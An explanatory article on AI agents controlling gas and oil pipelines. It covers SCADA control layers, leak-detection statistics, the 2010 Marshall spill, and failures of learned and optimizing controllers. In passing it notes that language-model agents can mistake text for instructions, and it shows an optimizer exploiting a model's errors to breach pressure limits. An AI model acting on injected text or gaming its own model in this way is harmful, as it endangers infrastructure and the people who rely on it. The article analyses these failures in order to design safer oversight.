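# AI agents that control pipelines and power grids: how they fail, how to make them fail safely, and who is responsible

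## How energy networks are controlled and what an AI agent adds

Operators run oil and gas pipelines and electricity grids remotely. A few people in a control room watch readings from equipment that may be hundreds of miles away and send it commands, such as to start a pump, close a valve or hold a certain pressure. Software has helped them for decades. Some software, called AI agents, can now read the same data, choose an action and issue the command without a person approving each one. How much harm or good an agent can do on a pipeline depends on the pipeline's components and which of its controls the agent can reach.

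### A barrel of oil and a parcel of gas

Crude oil leaves the field through small gathering lines and collects in tanks, and pumps then push it into a transmission pipeline. The *Fact Sheet* on these lines from the US pipeline safety regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), describes steel pipe from several inches to several feet across, running up to hundreds of miles at pressures that can exceed 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi). Friction lowers the pressure as the oil moves, so pump stations along the way restore it. The oil travels at a few miles an hour, often in a batch followed directly by another company's crude or another grade of fuel. Meters record what enters and leaves. Block valves can shut off a section of pipe, and breakout tanks can hold oil that the line downstream cannot take. The pipeline delivers the oil to a refinery or a storage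 terminal.

Natural gas follows a similar path to oil but uses different machinery. A processing plant first removes contaminants and heavier liquids, according to the US Energy Information Administration's guide *Natural gas explained*. Compressors then push the gas through the pipeline, as pumps do for oil. Compressor stations are 40 to 100 miles apart, according to *Just the Facts Wellhead to Burner* from PIOGA, a Pennsylvania industry association. The compressors burn part of the gas they move, so running a badly chosen combination of them wastes fuel. At the end of the pipeline, a local distributor receives the gas at a "citygate" and lowers its pressure for homes and businesses.

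Gas also compresses, which oil barely does, and this shapes how people control it. The gas stored under pressure in the pipe is the linepack, and it buffers differences between supply and demand. On a major pipeline it can come to well over 1 billion cubic feet, according to Treat (2015), in *SCADA And Telemetry In Gas Transmission Systems*. Software estimates it from the dimensions of each segment and live pressure readings, roughly as

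linepack = V × (p / p₀) × (T₀ / T) / Z

where V is the volume inside the pipe, p and T are the gas's average absolute pressure and temperature, p₀ and T₀ are the standard conditions for measuring gas, and Z corrects for the way real gas departs from the ideal gas law. Take 50 miles of pipe with an inside diameter of 35 inches, at 800 psi and with Z at 0.88. It holds about 110 million cubic feet. Letting the average pressure sag by 50 psi releases about 7 million of that. If the line normally carries 1 billion cubic feet a day, those 7 million cover a total loss of supply for ten minutes, or a 10 percent shortfall for a little over an hour and a half.

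When gas supply falters, control room staff usually have some time to think. They have much less on an oil pipeline, and generation has to match demand within seconds on an electricity grid. But any stored gas that staff use at noon will not be available for the evening peak.

### What "rerouting" means

Pipelines have few side roads, and the word "rerouting" covers several quite different physical operations.

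The mildest option is to open a parallel line. Many large interstate gas pipelines are "looped", with two or more pipes running side by side in the same strip of land, as Citizens Energy Group's *Distribution System* explains. Opening a connecting valve shifts part of the flow from one pipe to the other. There are more ways to route the gas where several pipelines meet. Hennings, Anderson and colleagues (2021) studied such junctions with one of Germany's largest gas network companies in *Controlling transient gas flow in real-world pipeline intersection areas*. At these junctions, compressors, valves and regulators in one large plant jointly determine where the gas goes. Most earlier research had treated these plants in a highly simplified way, which is a reason for caution about any controller trained or tested only on simplified versions.

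Operators can also use storage when a line is damaged or congested. A gas company can withdraw gas stored in depleted fields, aquifers or salt caverns near its customers, so it needs less from the line. An oil company can send the flow into tanks until they fill up.

A command can reverse the flow in a pipeline only if the pipeline's stations have the necessary equipment. A compressor or pump pushes from its inlet to its outlet, so each station needs extra pipes and valves to swap the two connections to the line, and meters that measure in both directions.

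As a last resort, operators cut off some customers, and contracts largely determine which customers lose service first. INGAA (2024), the trade association of US interstate gas pipelines, distinguishes firm service, which the pipeline guarantees except in extraordinary circumstances, from cheaper interruptible service, which it may reduce or suspend under its published terms. An INGAA survey found that interstate pipelines delivered 99.79 percent of firm commitments to customers' primary delivery points. Software that closes a delivery valve to reroute gas is therefore also making a commercial decision, and possibly a safety decision if the customer is a hospital or a power plant.

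### Layers of control, from milliseconds to days

The fastest protection on a pipeline contains little or no software. A relief valve releases oil or gas when the pressure exceeds a preset level, and pressure switches trip (stop) a pump or compressor. Both work in milliseconds to seconds, without a message from the control room. Many sites add a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the process to a safe state. These devices can also fail. PHMSA's *Fact Sheet* on pressure control and relief valves warns that a valve's setting can drift or be wrong from the start, so that the valve opens too early or not at all.

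Local controllers come next and react within seconds. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer at the station, reads the outlet pressure and adjusts a valve or a pump's speed to hold that pressure at its setpoint, the target value. The usual method, the PID loop, adds up three corrections, based on the size of the present error, the error accumulated over time, and how fast the error is changing. To get 900 psi at the outlet, a person changes the setpoint to 900, and the PLC finds the valve position. On a gas line, as Treat describes, each compressor typically has its own PLC, and a station PLC above them exchanges data with them and the control room.

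Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems make the exchange possible. According to PHMSA's *Fact Sheet* on remote control centers, instruments feed a remote terminal unit at the site, which turns their signals into digital data. The unit sends the data over a telephone line or satellite link, for example every 5 or 15 seconds or whenever a value changes. SCADA records and displays the data and raises alarms. Commands travel the same route in reverse. Control room staff, whom US rules call "controllers", work at this level around the clock, and their decisions typically take minutes.

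According to PHMSA, control centers often take time to confirm what they see on the screen with people at the site before they act. An AI agent connected to SCADA receives a table of numbers, some of them 15 seconds old. On a large network, the SCADA system handles hundreds of thousands of data points. Unless its designers build in a similar check, the agent will act on those numbers alone.

Planning is the slowest layer, operating over hours to days. Customers nominate the volumes they want to ship, schedulers combine these into a plan, and software compares the plan with actual flows. Learned models can help with planning too, but they can also be wrong. In *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation*, Adebiyi, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model to predict how far the lowest pressure in a gas network would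 stay above its limit, and used its predictions to choose compressor schedules for a whole day. The model's uncertainty estimates had to be accurate for the specific schedules the optimizer picked, which is harder than being accurate on average. When flows changed through the day, the model still underestimated the risk of low pressure in some hours. A further correction brought the rate of pressure violations closer to the chosen tolerance, with little extra compressor work.

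An AI agent could sit at several of these levels, with very different powers.

| Layer | Reacts in | What an AI agent could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valves and protective trips | Milliseconds to seconds | Nothing, if these are to work when the agent is wrong |
| Local controllers | Seconds | Run as a small trained model inside the station's own computer |
| SCADA and control room | Minutes | Change setpoints, start and stop pumps, open and close valves |
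| Planning | Hours to days | Schedule compressors, storage and deliveries |

The SCADA level matters most for pipelines because an agent there can reach nearly every piece of remote equipment through commands the equipment already accepts. A station PLC cannot distinguish a setpoint sent by a person from one sent by a program unless engineers have built in a way to do so. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. This joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes predictive models as typical of the operational layers and language models as typical of business networks.

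### Fixed automation, learned controllers and language-model agents

Pipeline valves have closed without human help for decades. A typical automatic shut-off valve has a device beside it that measures pressure. If the pressure falls faster than a chosen rate for longer than a chosen time, the valve closes. An engineer wrote that rule, and other engineers can read it. The rule may be bad and close the valve on a healthy pipeline, but the same readings will still produce the same result next year.

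The label "AI" does not reliably separate older control devices from newer ones. CISA counts conventional PLC routines, and even a class of safety instrumented systems, as AI that does not use machine learning. By that definition, a company that reports "AI" closing its valves could be describing very old technology. The useful distinction is whether a person wrote the rule for choosing an action or the software learned it from data.

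To make a learned controller, engineers build a model of the process and train the controller on it, usually by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, a formula scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The finished controller turns a fixed set of readings into a fixed set of commands. Imubit, which sells such controllers to process plants, stresses that because training happens offline, the controller needs no optimization calculation when it chooses a command. This makes it fast, but it also means that the controller's behavior in a situation nobody simulated depends on whatever the training happened to produce, and engineers have no written rule to consult.

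A language-model agent receives a goal or a question in words, plans in steps and calls tools, such as a hydraulic simulator to test a valve closure or a maintenance database to see whether the valve is out of service. Unlike a learned controller, it can handle a request that nobody foresaw. But it takes longer to reach an answer, and CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can give different outputs. CISA's guidance says language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions in industrial control.

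The products now on sale for this work mostly advise operators. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company announcement from September 2026, describes four cooperating AI agents that look for developing faults and help plant staff resolve them.

### Advice, approval and closed-loop operation

*Proactively Protecting Pipeline Infrastructure with Digital Agents*, from the US energy research organization GTI Energy, describes digital agents that either present information to people or act on it themselves, for example by closing a valve. In practice, an agent can also fall between the two.

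In advisory operation, the software suggests actions and a person carries them out using the same screens as before. If the software fails, the person loses a source of advice, but no pipeline equipment moves. When a person must approve each action, the software prepares the command and sends it once they click to accept. The person can still reject the command, but how useful this is depends on how much time they have and how much of the evidence the screen shows. In closed-loop operation, the AI's output goes straight to the equipment.

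Engineers can limit an agent's authority in closed-loop operation by defining an operating envelope, the limits on pressure, flow and rate of change within which the agent may act alone. For example, an envelope might let an agent move one station's outlet setpoint between 850 and 950 psi, by no more than 10 psi a minute, and require it to hand control back to staff if the readings are more than 30 seconds old. Process plants, where AI already controls some units directly, use this arrangement. Imubit describes a controller that writes setpoints within limits set by the plant's engineers, while the safety instrumented systems stay independent of it.

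Having a person approve every command is probably the safe choice for rare, weighty commands, but it works poorly for frequent ones. Starting up or shutting down a pipeline can take hundreds or thousands of manual commands, according to CruxOCM (2022), a Canadian company that sells software to automate them. Its chief executive, Vicki Knott, who trained as a control room operator for the Keystone oil pipeline, says in Silicon Foundry's *Ecosystem Spotlight* that the company has watched staff click in SCADA almost once a second for more than an hour. Knott has a product to sell, but whatever the exact rate, a person approving commands anywhere near that often cannot review each one.

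### What pipeline companies use today

*Optimal compression in natural gas networks* (Misra, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reported that many pipelines still chose their compressor settings by intuition and experience. In tests on models of real pipelines, a mathematical optimizer consistently did better than methods imitating that practice. The large pipeline companies have since adopted similar tools, and the best-documented ones recommend settings to operators.

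In 2021, TC Energy, which operates one of North America's largest gas networks, introduced a system called "Autonomous Pipeline". Despite its name, the system is "not fully autonomous", according to the company's *Better operational decision-making through machine learning* (2021). The company explains there that computer models evaluate millions of possible scenarios and reduce them to a page of recommendations for control room staff.

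TC Energy's later Compression Optimization Tool has a narrower job. Every 15 minutes it checks each of the company's US compressor stations for a combination of machines that would burn less fuel, and supervisors validate any suggestion before staff carry it out. AVEVA's *Natural gas pipeline operator drives major emissions reductions with AI-powered compression optimization*, a page by the company that supplies the underlying data software, reports that TC Energy carried out 180 recommendations between June 2023 and January 2025 and avoided 54,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about nine recommendations a month and 300 tons for each. At that pace, human review takes very little work. AVEVA does not report how many suggestions the supervisors rejected, which would be better evidence of how the tool might behave without them.

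Enbridge uses a comparable tool on its pipelines for oil and other liquids. Its Energy Optimizer gives control center staff real-time information about power use, and the staff decide how to move the product (Enbridge, 2024).

In 2020 Phillips 66 began testing pipeBOT, CruxOCM software that automates pipeline start-ups and shutdowns, according to InnovationMap's *Houston energy giant expands implementation of Canadian startup's tech*. By June 2022 Phillips 66 was using it in production and had committed to extending it to more pipelines. CruxOCM said the software would cut the number of commands staff enter by up to 85 percent. According to an undated CruxOCM brochure, a person makes two changes at the console, and the software sends every other change into SCADA on that person's behalf. Cenit, a Colombian pipeline company, ran a proof of concept of the same product in 2021.

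That is closed-loop operation, in which a person chooses the goal and software issues the commands. It is less clear whether pipeBOT is also a learned controller. An Oil & Gas IQ profile says that CruxOCM combines physics-based methods with machine learning, but not which one selects the commands. A start-up sequence could run largely on fixed rules. There is also little evidence about safety. CruxOCM's 2022 release claims safer operation but does not count trips, pressure excursions or times when staff had to take over.

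CruxOCM has since become more ambitious. In *How Midstream Automation Can Secure America's Energy Future*, Le and Knott (2026) promote "agentic" systems that continuously adjust pump speeds and chemical injection. They say closed-loop automation can get 7 to 12 percent more throughput from an existing pipeline by holding it at its true hydraulic limit. That figure is a vendor's claim, and the article leaves out a risk. Staff run a line below its limit, which gives them room for mistakes. Software that holds the line at its limit removes that margin, so it needs to be right more often than the staff it takes over from.

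Suppose an agent on a gas line has closed-loop authority, and the meters at the two ends of a section start to disagree. The agent has to determine whether gas is escaping or a meter has drifted, then decide whether to close a valve, slow a compressor or do nothing. If it acts, the pressure in the pipe changes, which affects the next station, customers and perhaps a power plant that burns the gas. If the command was a bad one, relief valves and trips have to protect the pipe. If the agent stops working partway through, a simpler form of control has to take over. Afterwards, someone has to take responsibility for what the agent did.

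## Detecting a leak, and why most alarms can be false

The meter readings at the two ends of a pipeline section never match exactly, because meters have errors, the amount of oil or gas inside the pipe changes from minute to minute, and occasionally the pipe is leaking. Leak detection software has to tell these causes apart, usually from the flow and pressure readings that SCADA already collects. Real leaks are so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. These false alarms matter much more once an AI agent can close a valve in response.

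### Balancing what goes in against what comes out

The most basic method is bookkeeping. Over some period, the software calculates

imbalance = volume in − volume out − change in linepack

and raises an alarm if the imbalance exceeds a threshold. The simplest systems leave out the linepack term. Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012), in *Leak Detection Study*, a review for PHMSA, explain why this works only over long periods. The volume flowing through keeps adding up, while the volume inside the pipe stays within a fairly narrow range, so the neglected term eventually becomes small by comparison. Over a few minutes it can swamp a leak, especially when a pump starts, the product changes or the line carries gas. A fast balance therefore catches only large leaks, and a slow one lets a small leak run for hours.

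Correcting for linepack shortens the wait, but the software has to estimate the linepack from a limited number of pressure and temperature readings. In the 50-mile gas section from the earlier example, each psi of average pressure corresponds to about 140,000 cubic feet of gas. If the line carries 1 billion cubic feet a day, a 3 psi error in estimating the change in average pressure over an hour looks the same as a leak of 1 percent of the flow. Shaw and colleagues think these methods apply to gas in principle, but say most gas companies avoid them because of this problem. Two oil industry groups that commented on the draft doubted that the methods apply to gas even in principle (API/AOPL, 2012).

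Meter drift is harder to handle because it does not average out. On an oil line carrying 12 million gallons a day, an outlet meter that reads half a percent low creates an apparent leak of 60,000 gallons a day. An engineer can stop the false alarms by setting the threshold above that figure, but the system will then miss a real leak of the same size.

More elaborate systems run a real-time hydraulic model of the pipeline. The model solves the equations of fluid flow using live readings, then either compares its predicted flows and pressures with the measured ones or supplies a better linepack figure for the balance. It can track the changing conditions of a start-up, which would make a simple balance inaccurate. But it needs careful calibration and correct data on which valves are open.

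A vapor pocket in an oil line can cause a false leak alarm. The pocket forms where the pressure drops low enough for the oil to vaporize, often on high ground or after a shutdown, and it separates the liquid on either side. Engineers call this column separation. When the pumps restart, oil fills the pocket before it reaches the far end, so more oil enters the line than leaves it, as in a leak. The leak-detection model assumes the pipe is full of liquid, so its predictions become unreliable.

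Sometimes the balance is unavailable. In 2021 Enbridge replaced an old oil line in the US Midwest. Enbridge (2022) told regulators that its balance system could not raise alarms while crews purged the old line, or for up to 72 hours after they first filled the new one. The company relied on other checks during those periods, including pressure monitoring and visual surveillance. An AI agent needs to be told about such gaps, or it will treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that there is no leak.

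### Pressure waves and statistical tests

A leak that opens suddenly sends a drop in pressure along the pipe in both directions. Its size is roughly

Δp = −ρ × a × Δv

where ρ is the density of the fluid, a is the speed of the wave and Δv is the sudden change in the fluid's speed. In crude oil, a change of 1 centimeter per second lowers the pressure by a little over 1 psi. Comparing the arrival times at two sensors gives the location of the leak.

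The sharp front passes quickly, so this method works best with sensors that take tens or hundreds of readings a second. Ordinary SCADA readings are too slow, because the wave travels about three miles in the 5 seconds between them. A leak that grows gradually produces no sharp front. A stopping pump or a moving valve produces a wave similar to a leak's. The wave also dies away quickly in gas. Companies therefore often use a mass balance to detect the leak and the pressure readings to locate it.

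Statistical tests address a different weakness, the fixed threshold. One common test keeps a running score of the imbalance readings:

new score = old score + (Δμ / σ²) × (R − μ − Δμ/2)

Here R is the latest imbalance, μ and σ² are its normal average and variance, and Δμ is the extra imbalance that a leak of a chosen size would cause. The score rises when R is closer to μ + Δμ than to μ, and falls when it is closer to μ. The software raises an alarm when the score passes an upper limit, rules out a leak when the score drops below a lower limit, and otherwise waits for more data. This can catch a small, steady leak whose imbalance never crosses a fixed threshold. But the formula treats all errors as random and unbiased, so a small, steady meter error pushes the score up in the same way.

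Engineers usually tune such a system by running it for two or three weeks, assuming that the line has no leaks, and adjusting it until it raises no alarms. Three weeks without an alarm is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because a system that averages ten false alarms a year has a better than even chance of raising none in that time. The assumption that the line has no leaks can also be wrong. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) tested a statistical detector on two years of data from a benchmark water network. The first leak began in the second week and lasted until the final period, so clean training data was hard to find. In one area, the detector responded correctly to an existing leak, but that response made later leaks harder to detect.

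### Learned detectors

A learned detector learns to recognize leaks from examples of leaking and healthy pipes. Published accuracies often approach 100 percent, but a recent audit shows how misleading they can be. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined a detector from their own research program that had a reported accuracy of 100 percent. The data came from a six-meter laboratory loop carrying air and water, with two small holes that the researchers could open. The detector used short stretches of data from two pressure sensors to decide how many of the holes were leaking.

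In the original test, the detector was trained on the earlier part of each 30-second recording and tested on the later part, so every combination of air and water speed in the test had also appeared in training. When Suleiman and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a larger set of recordings, accuracy was 93.3 percent. They then held out one combination of speeds at a time, trained the detector on the rest, and tested it on the held-out combination. Accuracy fell to 59.1 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. The detector raised a false alarm on 34.1 percent of the leak-free samples and missed 10.2 percent of the leaks.

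Eight other types of model also did poorly, so the choice of algorithm was not the main problem, but it did affect false alarms. A neural network with about the same overall accuracy as the original detector had a false-alarm rate of 16.4 percent, less than half the original detector's rate. A company comparing products on accuracy alone would miss that difference.

Suleiman and colleagues warn against applying these rates, which were measured on a six-meter loop, to a working pipeline. A pipeline company changes flow rates, products and pump combinations all the time, and a leak may start under a rare condition that was missing from the detector's training data. CISA adds that models can become less accurate as a process changes, so a detector that passed a fair test when new may fail it two years later.

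### How often detectors are right in practice

The best public record of how companies discover leaks is now old. Shaw and colleagues reviewed the reports that US pipeline companies filed between January 2010 and July 2012, which included 197 releases of oil and other hazardous liquids along pipeline routes, outside the companies' own sites. Control rooms, including their software, were first to identify about 17 percent of these releases. Members of the public were first to identify 45, or 23 percent. In 86 of the releases, the line had working leak detection software, which identified the leak first in 17 of them.

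The software did not necessarily miss the other 69. Some leaks were probably too small for any balance to detect, and a passer-by may have noticed others first. The technology has also improved. *Pipeline Leak Detection Technology* (2012), from the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation, describes a test on one pipeline in which a newer system detected a withdrawal of fluid in under an hour, compared with fourteen hours for the existing system. But withdrawing fluid to imitate a leak tests only detection, not how often the system raises false alarms in normal operation.

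A test can also make alarms look more trustworthy than they will be in use. *Wireless Gas Leak Detection and Localization* (2026) describes a network of gas sensors for industrial sites that detected 55 of 60 deliberate leaks and gave 7 false alarms in three days, so 89 percent of its alarms were real. At a site with one real leak a year, the same rate of false alarms would produce about 850 false alarms a year. Staff would have good reason to stop believing the alarms, even though the sensors worked as well as they did in the test.

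The same arithmetic applies to a much better detector. The following numbers are illustrative. A system that tests for a leak every 5 minutes runs 105,120 tests a year. If it gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 tests, that makes 10.5 false alarms a year. Suppose the line has 0.05 real leaks a year, or one every 20 years, and the system detects 80 percent of them. It then gives 0.04 real alarms a year, and the share of alarms that are real is

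0.04 / (0.04 + 10.5) ≈ 0.4 percent

Better sensitivity barely helps, because even a system that detected every leak would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 0.5 percent. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 2.6 million tests, and confirming that rate would take decades of leak-free data from a single line.

The calculation is only a rough guide, because false alarms tend to come in clusters, for example during start-ups. Its result is fairly close to an estimate in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, where a pipeline safety expert named Kuprewicz estimates that leak alarms are false 99 times out of 100. That is one expert's impression, and the true figure must vary a great deal between pipelines.

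### When an automatic shutdown pays

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a shutdown if a leak would do enough damage. Let p be the probability that the line is leaking, C the cost of a false shutdown, and L the extra damage from leaving a real leak unanswered. Shutting down has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × L. Shutting down is cheaper when

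p > C / (C + L)

If C is $0.5 million and L is $20 million, again as an illustration, the threshold is 2.4 percent. An agent following this rule would be right to shut the line down at the threshold, even though more than 97 of every 100 such shutdowns would be unnecessary.

The single alarm above gives a 0.4 percent probability of a leak, which is below the threshold for a shutdown. Suppose a vapor sensor beside the pipe also responds, and that this is ten times as likely when there is a leak as when there is none. The odds of a leak after the first alarm were about 1 to 263. The sensor's response multiplies them by ten, to about 1 to 26, or a probability of 3.7 percent. That is above the threshold, so the agent should shut the line down.

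This works because the vapor sensor and the flow meters give false readings for different reasons. A second leak detection program that reads the same meters adds much less. Suppose that, on its own, it raises an alarm in 90 percent of leaks and 9 percent of the time otherwise, so that its alarm also looks like tenfold evidence. If a drifting meter has already caused a false alarm in the first program, it will probably cause one in the second too, say 80 percent of the time. After the first alarm, the second is then only 90/80 times as likely with a leak as without one, and it raises the probability of a leak from 0.38 to 0.43 percent. An agent that counted two such programs as independent tenfold confirmations would arrive at 28 percent and shut down a healthy pipeline because of one bad meter.

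Shaw and colleagues describe combining several statistical alarms into one "much more reliable" measure, and they recommend using at least two methods based on entirely separate physical principles. The combination works only if the methods are independent. This is especially important for a language-model agent, which might read a SCADA alarm, the hydraulic model's alarm and a shift note mentioning both, and count them as three pieces of evidence when all three come from the same meter.

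The threshold also depends on the cost of the response. If stopping the line would cut off a power plant in winter and C were $5 million, the threshold would rise to 20 percent. If sending a crew to look costs $10,000 and would halve the damage from a real leak, the visit pays whenever the probability of a leak is above 0.1 percent, so even the single alarm justifies a visit. An agent that can only close the valve or do nothing lacks the most useful response to a doubtful alarm, which is to send a crew.

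### Seventeen hours at Marshall

A common way to handle false alarms is to have a person confirm each alarm before anyone acts. The July 2010 spill near Marshall, Michigan, shows that this can fail badly. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

Enbridge's Line 6B, a 30-inch crude oil pipeline, broke open at 5:58 p.m. on July 25, in the last minute of a planned shutdown, so control room staff in Edmonton, Alberta, were already expecting unusual pressures. Three alarms from the Marshall pump station appeared almost at once. Within five minutes the leak detection system, which used a real-time hydraulic model, gave its most serious category of alarm. The system's analyst attributed the alarm to column separation. It then cleared, as it always did when the flow stopped,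 and the staff stopped worrying about it. The shift lead who took over that evening told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarm.

Staff restarted the line at 4:04 the next morning, and the leak alarm returned eight minutes later. A second analyst also diagnosed column separation. Enbridge required staff to shut the line down if they could not explain abnormal readings within 10 minutes. It had adopted this rule after a 1991 spill of 1.7 million gallons in Minnesota, in which staff had also attributed the signs of a rupture to column separation and instrument error. This time a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the pipe, and pumping continued for about an hour. Oil was entering the line at 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons in all. The console operator wondered aloud whether the line had drained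 during the shutdown or was leaking.

On a call with a supervisor, the analyst said the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation. This argument was circular, since the software's own display was a main reason for thinking there was column separation. The staff restarted the line at 7:20 and pumped for another half hour.

Later that morning, a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line near Marshall. The manager thought it unnecessary because the weather was perfect and someone would have smelled a rupture and called. Residents had been calling 911 about the smell since the previous evening, and firefighters had searched for a gas leak, but none of this had reached Enbridge. At 11:17 a.m. a gas utility worker phoned the control room to report oil in a creek. Staff closed valves on either side of the break within about a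 minute. The pipeline had released an estimated 843,444 gallons, 81 percent of it during the two restarts. By 2012 the cleanup had cost more than $767 million.

The staff's mistake was partly a reasonable response to their experience. In 2010 the analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift, or about 1,200 to 3,100 a year across the pipelines they covered. One analyst said three of every five calls were typically due to column separation. Few of the staff had encountered a rupture. SCADA used the same sound for every alarm, however urgent. CISA's guidance warns that AI can worsen this kind of overload, because false alarms distract staff and can lead to further human error.

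But the people checking the alarm also added very little new evidence. The operators, shift leads and supervisor largely relied on the analysts' diagnosis, so their agreement amounted to one opinion. They had better evidence on their own screens, where the pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 psi, however hard they pumped. The land there was nearly flat, which made a vapor pocket unlikely, and none of the line's three column separation alarms in the previous year had been near Marshall. The lack of calls, which the manager cited, was also weak evidence against a leak. Even if half of all ruptures led to a call to the company within that time, hearing nothing would only halve the odds of a leak.

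A simple interlock that enforced the 10-minute rule would have cut both restarts short without any AI. This would have helped much more than a detector that shut down the pipeline at every leak alarm, which would have stopped Enbridge's lines several times a day. The staff were right about nearly all the alarms they dismissed, so the accident doesn't show that software should have made the decision alone. An automatic shutdown would not have prevented the rupture either, because the line was already stopping when it ruptured.

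Confirmation failed at Marshall because the people providing it all relied on the same readings and the same diagnosis. A patrol would have provided an independent check, and by the arithmetic above it was worth sending long before anyone was confident of a leak. The decision to restart the line also needed a stricter test than a decision to keep it running. With the line already stopped, waiting a few more hours would have done relatively little harm, so even a small chance of a rupture was enough reason to wait. An AI agent with authority to restart a line should have to produce independent evidence that the pipe is intact. An alarm that clears after the flow stops should not count as such evidence.

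A settlement with the US government later required Enbridge to run several detection systems on these pipelines. Enbridge (2023) lists the material balance, a separate 24-hour alarm and a rupture detection system, as well as a team that responds to every alarm. Having several systems helps because a sudden rupture looks different from a slow leak. But on the replacement line that Enbridge filled in 2021, the material balance and the rupture detector use the same flow meters and pressure sensors, so a faulty instrument could set off both alarms at once.

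## How an AI agent chooses an action, and how the choice goes wrong

Suppose the evidence points to a leak, and an AI agent closes the valves on either side of it. The gas the line was carrying now has to take another route, or some customers will go without. The agent needs to work out which routes exist, how much each can carry and which action is best. It can get this wrong even when it has identified the leak correctly.

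### What the pipes allow

Gas has to balance at every junction: the flow arriving equals the flow leaving plus whatever customers take there. Friction links flow and pressure in each pipe. For steady flow,

p₁² − p₂² = w × f²

where p₁ and p₂ are the pressures at the upstream and downstream ends, f is the flow and w is the pipe's resistance, which grows with length and falls steeply with diameter. The squares arise because gas expands as its pressure drops. The same mass of gas then has to move faster, so it loses more pressure per mile near the end of the pipe than near the start. Tasseff, Coffrin and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Gas Maximal Load Delivery for Multi-contingency Analysis*, derive this relation, the Weymouth equation, by assuming level pipe and a constant temperature.

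Other equipment adds more rules. A compressor multiplies the pressure by some ratio, up to a maximum. An open valve makes the pressures on its two sides equal, and a closed one stops the flow and lets them differ. The pressure at every junction must stay between the minimum customers need and the maximum the pipe can bear.

Suppose two identical lines run side by side from a compressor station at 70 bar (about 1,000 psi) to a city at 60 bar, each carrying half the gas. The difference in squared pressures is 4,900 − 3,600 = 1,300. If one line closes, the other must carry twice as much gas, which requires four times that difference, or 5,200. Even if the pressure at the city fell to zero, the difference would be only 4,900, so one line cannot carry the full flow, whatever settings the software tries.

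If the city can accept 40 bar, the available difference in squared pressure is 4,900 − 1,600 = 3,300. The flow in the remaining line rises by a factor of √(3,300 / 1,300), or about 1.59, so the line carries about 80 percent of the former total.

Small changes to the equipment change this answer a lot. If the station could raise its outlet pressure to 82.5 bar, and the pipe could bear it, the remaining line would deliver the full flow at 40 bar. If a valve connected the two lines halfway along, staff would need to close only the leaking half of one line, and the full flow would still reach the city at about 40.6 bar. An agent whose model of the network left out that valve would cut off a fifth of the supply unnecessarily.

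If neither option exists, linepack can cover the gap for a while, and then someone has to decide who loses the other 20 percent. Tasseff and colleagues treat this decision as an optimization problem. They give each delivery a priority, and their software looks for the valve and compressor settings that deliver the most high-priority gas through a damaged network. They tested it with random damage on nine network models with 11 to 4,197 junctions. The exact problem was hard to solve on large networks, partly because every valve adds a yes-or-no choice. A simplified version often finished in under ten seconds on all but the largest network, but it loosens the flow equation, so its answer is only an upper limit on what the real pipes can deliver.

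The optimizer uses priorities that someone must set beforehand, such as whether a power plant ranks above a factory. Contracts settle only some of these priorities.

### Three ways to choose an action

An agent can solve these equations each time it has to act, use a controller trained on many simulated cases, or use a language model that plans the work and calls other software for the calculations. The timings below are rough.

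| Method | Inputs | Outputs | Time to choose | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated optimization | Readings, a demand forecast, a model of the network | A schedule of setpoints and valve positions | Seconds to minutes | Wrong model, or no solution at all |
| Learned controller | A fixed list of readings | A fixed list of commands | Under a second | Badly chosen reward, unfamiliar conditions |
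| Language-model agent | A request in words, documents, results from tools | Calls to tools, a plan, an explanation | Several seconds to a minute or two | Invented facts, inconsistent judgment, text mistaken for an instruction |

Model predictive control is repeated optimization. The software works out the best schedule for the next several hours, sends only the first step to the equipment, then takes new readings and solves the problem again. Repeating the calculation corrects some mistakes. If demand is higher than forecast, for example, pressure falls, and the next schedule starts from that lower pressure.

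Recalculating the schedule helps less when the model is wrong. If SCADA still shows the closed line as open, the optimizer predicts 60 bar at the city and keeps sending gas on that basis. The falling pressure appears in the next set of readings, but every new schedule is still calculated as if the line were open.

Optimization can also make a good model perform badly. Adebiyi and colleagues, whose learned pressure model for compressor schedules came up earlier, ran a simpler test with steady flows on a simulated network of eight junctions and three compressors. They trained the model on 722 solved cases and checked it on 4,490 others. Its predictions were accurate, and its 90 percent uncertainty ranges contained the true answer 87 percent of the time. They then had an optimizer use the model to choose compressor settings for 500 simulated days, allowing a 1 percent risk of low pressure. The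 pressure fell below the minimum on 71 percent of those days, and the uncertainty ranges contained the true answer only 12.8 percent of the time.

The optimizer caused this by searching for the cheapest settings that the model rated as safe. Those are disproportionately the settings for which the model overestimates the pressure. The shortfalls were probably small, since the typical error at the chosen settings was a little over 1 bar against a 30-bar minimum. Still, a company relying on the usual accuracy checks would have expected five days with shortfalls and got 355. Spreading the training cases more evenly improved accuracy on held-out cases, but in a separate comparison the optimizer still broke the limit on 52 percent of days.

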